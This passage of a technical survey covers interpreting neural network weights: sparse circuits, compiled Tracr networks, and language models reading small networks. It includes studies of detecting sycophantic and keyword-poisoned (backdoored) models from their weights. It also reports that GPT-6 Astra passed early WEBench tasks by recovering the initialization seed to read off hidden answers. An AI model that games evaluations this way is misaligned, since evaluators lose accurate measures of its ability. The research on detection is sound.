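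For a fixed total number of weights, more zeros make the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues got better predictions and smaller circuits by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because scattered nonzero weights make poor use of hardware units designed for dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

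Gao and colleagues therefore think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls it a challenge to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Most of the nonzero weights also remain unexplained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests single feed-forward weights by having a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. To pass, the rule must account for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably passed. In two models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one.

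The paper also calls the zero weights trivially interpretable because they contribute nothing. In the first model, about 99% of the weights are zero, so the successful rules explain only about 0.15% of all weights.

### Circuits that misrepresent the full model

A pruned circuit can perform its task well and still work differently from the model it came from. Drori found this in four ways:

- **A nonsense task.** The model had to continue sentences about girls with "when" and sentences about boys with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing between "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes.
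- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name in the sentence. In the circuit, the same head attended uniformly and relied on value channels that respond only to names.
- **Changed roles.** One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit.
- **Different generalisation.** In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned on sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the opposite of the second name's gender also works. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs found that rule and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those sentences.

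These failures are possible because pruning selects a whole set of nodes to discard, and the errors from removing them can cancel. Normalisation adds to the problem because the final vector is shorter with most nodes gone, so normalising it enlarges the remaining nodes' contributions. When Drori fixed the normalisation scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one.

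A comment on Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to remove, much like the removal test of Bushnaq and colleagues.

Gao and colleagues had shown that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly hurts its performance on the task. The nodes are therefore necessary, but they could still play a different role in the full model than in the circuit. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that circuits had much more trouble passing a stricter test, which replaces each discarded node's value with one from other text instead of the average. Drori set discarded nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than using averages and may have made them less faithful. The four failures are evidence against this way of finding circuits, but they don't settle whether sparse training is worthwhile.

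### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the network's operations as well as its connections. In its Discrete Transformer, each token carries a list of separate numbers, or variables, instead of a vector in which several quantities can overlap. Every module appends its result to the list, so earlier results remain available.

A module reads from this list through a matrix with one row per input. The row contains a score for every variable, and a function similar to softmax turns the scores into weights. Dividing the scores by a temperature first makes the weights more even or more concentrated. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, an ordinary softmax gives:

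| Temperature | Weights |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.000000002 |

Training lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1, so a module reads a mixture of all variables at first and only one at the end. Random noise in the scores varies which variables a module reads during training. The method also gradually replaces softmax with sparsemax, a similar function that can return exact zeros. At temperature 0.1, sparsemax turns the scores 2, 1 and 0 into exactly 1, 0 and 0.

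Attention heads select a single position in the same way and copy one number from it unchanged. Small feed-forward networks, which usually take two numbers and return one, do all the nonlinear arithmetic. A final weighted sum of the variables gives the answer.

### Turning the trained network into code

Zhang, Bi and colleagues can translate the heads and feed-forward networks separately because heads only copy and feed-forward networks only calculate. For each head, they test whether it nearly always attends to the position a fixed distance back or to the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each feed-forward network, they record its inputs and outputs, then use symbolic regression to search automatically for a short formula that fits them.

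They then assemble the program backwards from the final sum. After dropping variables with very small weights, they replace each remaining variable with its formula or copying rule, and repeat until only the inputs are left. Heads that fit neither pattern turned out not to matter. In one network, for example, no later module used the output of such a head.

One of their tasks is to decide whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. With $x$ for the current bit and $x'$ for the previous one, the extracted program computes

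$$v=3.57\,(x'-0.41)(x-0.41)-0.61,\qquad \hat y=-0.56\,v+0.17\,x+0.17\,x'.$$

Multiplying this out gives approximately $x+x'-2xx'$, an exact formula for the task. The program returns −0.01 for two ones and 1.00 for a one and a zero, so rounding gives the right answer. The coefficient of $x'$ in the second equation is the sum of 0.10 and 0.07, which come from two heads that both copy the previous bit.

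After rounding, the extracted programs were correct on the test data for 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. These include sums, maxima, bitwise logic, parity, addition modulo 3 and simulations of a spring and of gravity. The other four were binary addition (99% correct), balanced brackets (98%), binary division by 3 (67%) and motion in a magnetic field (2%). For five tasks with continuous values, only the error size is available, and it was small.

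In all four failures, the program's squared error was close to the network's training loss, which suggests that the translation worked but the network had not fully learned the task. The network may have struggled with brackets partly because each head can copy from only one token, whereas the bracket networks in the previous section counted by averaging over all tokens. When Zhang, Bi and colleagues allowed averaging in a separate test, they extracted a program for running means.

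A program with perfect test accuracy can still fail on inputs unlike those in the test. The program for running sums, for example, adds the previous total to the number nine positions back. That distance is correct for the ten-number inputs in the experiment but would be wrong for longer ones.

### Programs compiled into weights

To test methods for reading weights, it helps to have networks with a known algorithm. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that produces them. Its input is a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention and feed-forward layers. The compiler works in six steps:

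1. It draws the program as a graph of operations.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take.
3. It turns each operation into an attention head or a feed-forward layer, using hand-written templates.
4. It assigns these parts to layers.
5. It gives each variable its own directions in the token vector, perpendicular to those of all other variables.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has 14-dimensional token vectors, with 12 dimensions for the input. A feed-forward layer writes a 1 into the thirteenth dimension if the token is an x. An attention head then averages this number over the tokens so far and writes the result into the fourteenth. The head's 14-by-14 value-output matrix needs only one nonzero entry.

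Lindner and colleagues also used training to compress compiled networks. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained one added matrix that maps the token vectors into fewer dimensions, so that the compressed network would match the original after every layer. The counting program still worked with six dimensions. A sorting program kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The compiled version stored each item's target position using a separate slot for each possible position, while the compressed one seems to store it as a single number. Even this limited training changed how the network represents a variable, so the source program no longer describes it exactly.

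Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a transformer to take compiled weight matrices as input and write the RASP code they came from. They trained it on about 533,000 randomly generated programs and tested it on 1,000 new ones. It reproduced 26% of the programs exactly, and 73% of its outputs computed the same function as the original. One of these outputs used a different formula that gives the same result for all non-negative numbers, and the variable could never be negative.

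The functional matches may partly reflect how simple the programs were. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs. The decompiler was also about 1,000 times larger than the networks it could decompile.

Thurnherr and Riesen warn that ordinary training produces dense, unstructured weights, very different from compiled ones. Compiled weights are easier to read because each variable has its own coordinates and, as Sun and Toneva note, the network contains only the components its program needs. Rotating the internal space of the counting network would usually make all 196 entries of its value-output matrix nonzero. Lindner and colleagues suggest using such rotations to hide the structure, and consider success on compiled networks a minimum requirement for an interpretability method. Huang and colleagues can still decompile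 some ordinarily trained networks because they first rewrite the weights in terms of tokens and positions.

*InterpBench* (2024) contains 85 networks trained so that their heads and feed-forward layers play the same roles as those in a Tracr network, with additional heads that have no role. The algorithm is still known, but the weights are more realistic than Tracr's.

### What an enforced zero shows about ordinary models

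If a sparse network performs a task with a weight at exactly zero, the task doesn't require that connection, at least at the sparse network's level of performance. An ordinary network might still use the connection, because the sparse network's remaining weights were trained to work without it. The earlier list of reasons for near-zero blocks doesn't cover this case, because here the zero results from a rule the experimenter imposed.

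The Discrete Transformer built by Zhang, Bi and colleagues normally finds the larger of two numbers in a feed-forward network, by calculating $x'+\max(x-x',0)$. When they removed all feed-forward networks before training, the attention heads learned to attend to the larger number and copy it. The task therefore doesn't require the feed-forward calculation, even though the first network used it.

The same happened with their spring simulation, which normally calculates each position $y_t$ from the previous two and the current input $x_t$, as $y_t=y_{t-1}-y_{t-2}+x_t$. When they blocked access to those two positions, the network learned $y_t=-y_{t-3}+x_t+x_{t-1}$, which follows from applying the first formula twice.

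Claims about ordinary models therefore need separate evidence. Gao and colleagues found that dense models of similar ability also close long nested lists incorrectly. This fits the averaging explanation, though other mechanisms could fail on long lists too. Sparse and dense models also tend to do poorly on the same tokens, but this compares only their outputs.

Their most direct attempt uses bridges, which are trained maps between the internal activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. A bridge comes before every attention and feed-forward layer. Training adjusts the sparse model and the bridges together, so that one model can take over from the other partway through and still give nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

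Gao and colleagues then took a string that opened with a double quote and changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to indicate a single quote. When they used a bridge to apply this change to a four-layer dense model, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make "return True" look like "while True", raised the probability of a colon less steeply.

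The quote experiment is good evidence that the dense model's output depends on a direction that represents the quote type. But the edit bypasses the steps that normally produce this representation, so it doesn't show whether the dense model computes it with connections similar to the nine in the sparse circuit.

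## Language models that read the weights of small networks

In the previous sections, people or purpose-built programs read the weights, including a transformer trained only to decompile Tracr networks. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) instead gave the weights of small networks to a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and asked it what the networks did. Several groups repeated the experiments within weeks and found that such models are good at locating structure in weights but often misjudge its function.

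| Network | Weights | What Astra could use besides the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four game policies | 17,253 each | Nothing | Named all four games |
| Three image generators | 23,824 each | Nothing | Named all three shapes, but drew filled shapes as outlines |
| Middle layers of three character-level transformers | 7.2 million each | Python | Named the training language in 6 of 6 attempts and found exactly the right copying heads |
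| Pairs of language models, one of each pair sycophantic | 270 million each | Python | Failed in 4 of 4 attempts |
| The same kind of pairs | 270 million each | Python, and attention patterns on texts that Astra wrote | Found the sycophant in 3 of 3 pairs |

### A game policy with labelled inputs

The game policies take a 10-by-10 grid with five channels as input and choose a move. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, checked that the four prompts are identical apart from the weights, so their wording doesn't identify the game. But the prompts label the channels by role, such as "agent" or "obstacles", and every first-layer weight belongs to a known grid cell. In the Breakout network, the large weights for the agent channel are along the bottom row, which suggests a paddle.

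Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that these labels make the task fairly easy. Three lines of Python compute the size of the weights leaving each input cell, and a person can recognise most of the games from the resulting heatmap. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, explain the pattern in the heatmap. If a kind of object never appears in a cell, that input is always zero, so its weights get no gradient and keep their small starting values.

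Goworek and colleagues repeated the test with Astra and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Both models identified the right game in all 12 of their attempts. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, which shows that their answers depend on the weights.

To find out how much the models read beyond the layout, the researchers trained networks on three games of their own. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles appear in nine holes. Astra found all nine holes in every run, and for a less trained network that used only six, it found exactly those six. But it mostly missed how the games work. For example, its output described the agent collecting a mole by stepping on it, when the agent has to choose the "do nothing" action next to it.

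The one exception was in a shooting game, where the agent never leaves the middle row but the "up" and "down" actions have strong, specialised weights. In one of three runs, Astra inferred that these actions must fire at targets above and below, which a heatmap of the first layer doesn't show.

A simple statistic can do as well as a language model even without labels. In a test from *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science* (2026), one of a network's 51 unnamed inputs leaked the right answer during training and carried only noise afterwards. The language model, which had to find that input from the weights, did no better than a one-line calculation, such as picking the input with the largest first-layer weights.

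### Copying heads in a network that cannot run

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) wrote down the grading rules and then repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 on newly trained networks. Three of these networks were character-level transformers with four layers of six heads, trained on Python code, English and romanised Japanese. Kundu removed the token and position embeddings, the final normalisation and the output layer. The remaining 7.1 million weights don't show which character is which and can't be run on text. Claude could analyse the matrices in Python, but Kundu did not allow it to pass any input through a layer.

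Kundu found the right answer by running the complete models on random characters repeated twice. In each model, one head in the last layer clearly acted as an induction head, giving 36% to 57% of its attention to the character that had followed the earlier occurrence of the current character. Claude named this head in all 15 runs. It also named some weaker heads in the Python and English models, but every head it named had a higher measured score than every head it left out.

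Claude used the same method each time, although the prompt didn't suggest one:

1. It multiplied each head's factors into the query-key and value-output products and examined their eigenvalues or singular values.
2. It separated the directions that carry characters from those that carry positions.
3. It treated the first layer's position heads as rotations. If position embeddings lie on circles, moving back by one position is a rotation, and its angle reflects the distance.
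4. It multiplied matrices across layers to test whether a later head looks for what an earlier head has written, and compared the results with those for random matrices.

Step 4 works without embeddings for the same reason as the product $P_1^\top Q_2$ in the induction-head section.

Step 3 is less certain. Without the position embeddings, the angles give only relative distances, so Claude partly had to guess which head in the Python model attends exactly one position back. It also assumed that such heads must be in the first layer, so it missed the Python model's strongest one, which is in the third layer.

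Claude did much worse on the training language, answering "English" in all 15 runs with a confidence of 30% to 40%. It had a useful measurement, the number of directions the characters take up, which was about 75 to 100 for Python and 26 to 38 for the other two. But it argued that even the Python figure didn't fit source code, and it never considered romanised Japanese. In the original study, Astra named the language correctly every time, though Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra's confidence was only 0.48 to 0.62 among three candidates. Kundu gave no list of candidates, and the networks differed, so we can't attribute the gap to the models alone.

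Honnibal (2026) objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the original post mixes two techniques. Astra worked from raw numbers without tools only on networks of up to 172,000 weights, and it used Python for every language model. This is a fair objection to the claim that language models read weights "natively". It matters less for interpretability, because human researchers also use code to compute the same matrix products. Maier points out that Elhage and colleagues published the method for finding copying heads. The experiments therefore show that a language model can choose and carry out a known analysis unprompted, but they don't show a new kind of insight into weights.

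### Finding a sycophantic model

A sycophantic model agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra pairs of fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, and asked which version in each pair was sycophantic. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights, but identified the sycophantic model in all three pairs once it could see attention patterns. Maier notes that guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

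In Kundu's version, each training question contained a suggested answer. One model of each pair learned to answer correctly, and the other, the sycophant, learned to repeat the suggestion. Claude identified the sycophant from the weights in 6 of 6 attempts. It first noticed that the two models can't be told apart by the size of their weight changes. It then tested how strongly each head copies the answer labels, A to D and 1 to 4. In the notation of the induction-head section, this strength is the product $o_a^\top P e_a$ for a label $a$. Late heads in one model copied labels far more strongly, and Claude chose that model as the sycophant.

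This result is weaker than it looks. Both attempts on each pair pointed to the same head, so there are only three independent successes, which guessing would again produce one time in eight. Kundu also supplied the embeddings and the vocabulary, which Claude needed to compute the product, and it is unclear whether Astra had both. The honest models did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, so Claude only had to distinguish a model that copies from a model that doesn't.

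The heads Claude named from the weights ranked 10th or 11th out of 72 by how much more the sycophant attended to the suggestion. With access to attention patterns, Claude named heads that ranked first or second. The original claim was about what the heads copy, not where they attend, so this comparison doesn't refute it. Testing it would require removing the heads, which Kundu didn't do.

### Reading or recognising

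Another objection is that language models recognise well-known training set-ups and fill in the rest from memory. Kundu's experiments provide good evidence for this. Four policies for standard control tasks had unused inputs and outputs added so the network's shape wouldn't reveal the task. The resulting shape, eight inputs and four outputs, happened to match that of LunarLander, one of the four tasks. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts.

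*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) separated the two explanations more directly. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of small image classifiers as text, without tools or class names. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs whose ten classes have a well-known order. Claude correctly found two groups of outputs in the last layer, vehicles and animals.

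Ahmed then renumbered the outputs. Claude read the grouping from the weights and found the two groups in their new places. But it recalled the class names from the standard order, so every interpretation it gave of a pair of classes was wrong. When Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude still answered "CIFAR-10", with 45% confidence.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, try to prevent memorisation by training new networks, then permuting and rotating their internal coordinates. On ten reading tasks, where the models could not run the networks, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. These scores come from one random seed and at most two attempts per task. Changing the coordinates rules out memory of particular weights, but it doesn't answer Ahmed's objection, because a model can still use what it already knows about a famous dataset. The six holes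 in the Whac-A-Mole network are better evidence of reading, since Astra could not have known about them from anywhere else.

### WEBench and the limits of weights without data

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) presents WEBench, a benchmark of 210 tasks. In most of them, a language model has to produce a new or changed network, and in 54 it only has to answer a question about existing networks. GPT-6 Astra could write programs to analyse the weights and run a network up to 50 times, but it couldn't train anything. It passed 1,218 of 1,461 instances (83%).

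| What determines the right answer | Passed, all tasks | Passed, tasks that only ask about a network |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 64 of 64 |
| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 | 119 of 132 |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra didn't see | 514 of 742 | 97 of 183 |

One task in the first row uses a recurrent network with six counters. Astra had to calculate how many steps pass before each output repeats, which can be more than $10^{13}$. It read the counters' periods from the weights and combined them with the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if an output requires one counter with period 4 to be at 1 and another with period 6 to be at 3, it first appears at step 9 and then every 12 steps. Astra solved all 20 instances without running a network.

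Of the 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights. Astra never failed on weights that a program had written. Goworek and colleagues found something similar with a Breakout network that Astra had written, in which only 815 of 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two language models translated it into Python code that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. As with Tracr's compiled networks, success on such weights is weak evidence that language models can read trained ones.

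Trained weights are only part of the difficulty. Among instances with trained weights, Astra failed 6% when the answer didn't depend on unseen data and 31% when it did. The two causes are hard to separate completely because every task that supplied weights and depended on unseen data used trained weights.

Weights can also preserve information about the training data. A normalisation layer in one photo classifier stores the variance of each of 96 filters' outputs over the training photographs. Astra turned these variances into 96 linear equations and solved them for the correlations between colour values, without access to any photographs.

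In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined closely, Astra relied on an assumption that it hadn't properly checked. In one case, it assumed that similar weights mean equivalent behaviour. Given a classifier for 12 breeds of cats and dogs with its outputs shuffled, Astra had to work out which output stood for which breed, and confusing a single pair of look-alike breeds was enough to fail. It did the matching by weight similarity and passed only 2 of 12 instances in the versions of the task that gave it three names or none.

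Similarity is a poor guide to what weights do, because two sets of weights can be almost identical and still give opposite answers on the inputs that matter. For example, if two outputs have the weights $(1, 0.9)$ and $(0.9, 1)$, the cosine between them is 0.994, but the first output is larger for the input $(1,0)$ and the second is larger for $(0,1)$.

Running the network might have exposed some of these errors. On tasks that depend on unseen data, Astra failed 41% of the instances in which it never ran a network and 20% of those in which it did. However, the two groups contained different tasks, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of running a network.

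Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also compared Astra with later and competing models on 30 instances, three from each of ten tasks on which it had done worst:

| Model | Passed, all 30 instances | Passed, 15 instances with unseen photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97% | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 60% | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 1 |

Three models with downloadable weights passed 20% or less. GPT-6 Astra's score is artificially low because the researchers chose instances where it had done worst and didn't rerun it. It had passed 59% of all scored instances of the same ten tasks. The newer Astra does much better than even that, so most of these failures don't reflect a fixed limit on what can be read from the weights.

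### Weights that keep their starting values

In early versions of five groups of WEBench tasks, Astra found that it could get around the intended problem by recovering the seed of the random number generator that had initialized the weights. Some weights, like the unread entries in the regression networks, received no gradient during training, so they kept their initial values apart from weight decay. Astra tried to recover the seed in 25 instances and succeeded in 15.

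A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a program can in principle generate the starting weights for each one and compare them with the unchanged weights. In one instance, Astra used algebra instead. Every bit that the random number generator produces is a sum, modulo 2, of bits in its internal state, so enough known bits give a system of linear equations that can be solved for the state. In this instance the system had rank 19,968.

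Weight decay doesn't prevent this if it multiplies all the untouched weights by the same factor, as AdamW does. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.01, for example, they would keep 99.6% of their starting values after 392 steps, and dividing by 0.996 would restore them.

Once Astra had the seed, it could regenerate all the starting weights and read off hidden answers. The paper's main text doesn't explain how this works for shuffled outputs, but Astra could probably match weights that training left unchanged. Suppose a hidden unit is never active during training, so its weights to three outputs never change. If the file lists them as 0.12, −0.31 and 0.05, and the regenerated order is −0.31, 0.05 and 0.12, then the first output in the file was originally the third.

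Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded the affected instances and rebuilt the tasks. Astra then correctly named the shuffled outputs in none of five instances, down from four of five.

An inert weight therefore need not be near zero. It can hold a precise number that is unrelated to the task but shows how the network was made. But a weight that training didn't change isn't necessarily inert. In Kundu's sycophancy experiment, for example, the embeddings were frozen during fine-tuning, yet both models depend on them.

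Weights that training left unchanged also helped Claude in Kundu's control tasks. In a second version of the tasks, the networks had ten inputs, some of which were always zero. The rows of weights started out perpendicular to one another, so the rows for unused inputs should still have been perpendicular after training. In one attempt, Claude used this to count six working inputs, which correctly pointed to a task called Acrobot. Of its 28 responses in this version, only the 7 that mentioned unused inputs were right.

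Goworek and colleagues found a similar clue in a test for hidden sabotage. They trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights and poisoned one of each pair, so that a secret keyword made it produce gibberish. Astra received the weights as text and could not run code. When the poison was present throughout training, Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs. When the poison came only in extra training at the end, it was right in 7 of 10, and guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

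In the 10 successful runs, Astra found tokens, rare in normal text, whose embeddings were trained in the poisoned model but looked freshly initialised in the clean one. It identified these tokens as the secret keyword, but they more likely came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. Astra did not find the actual keyword in any run.
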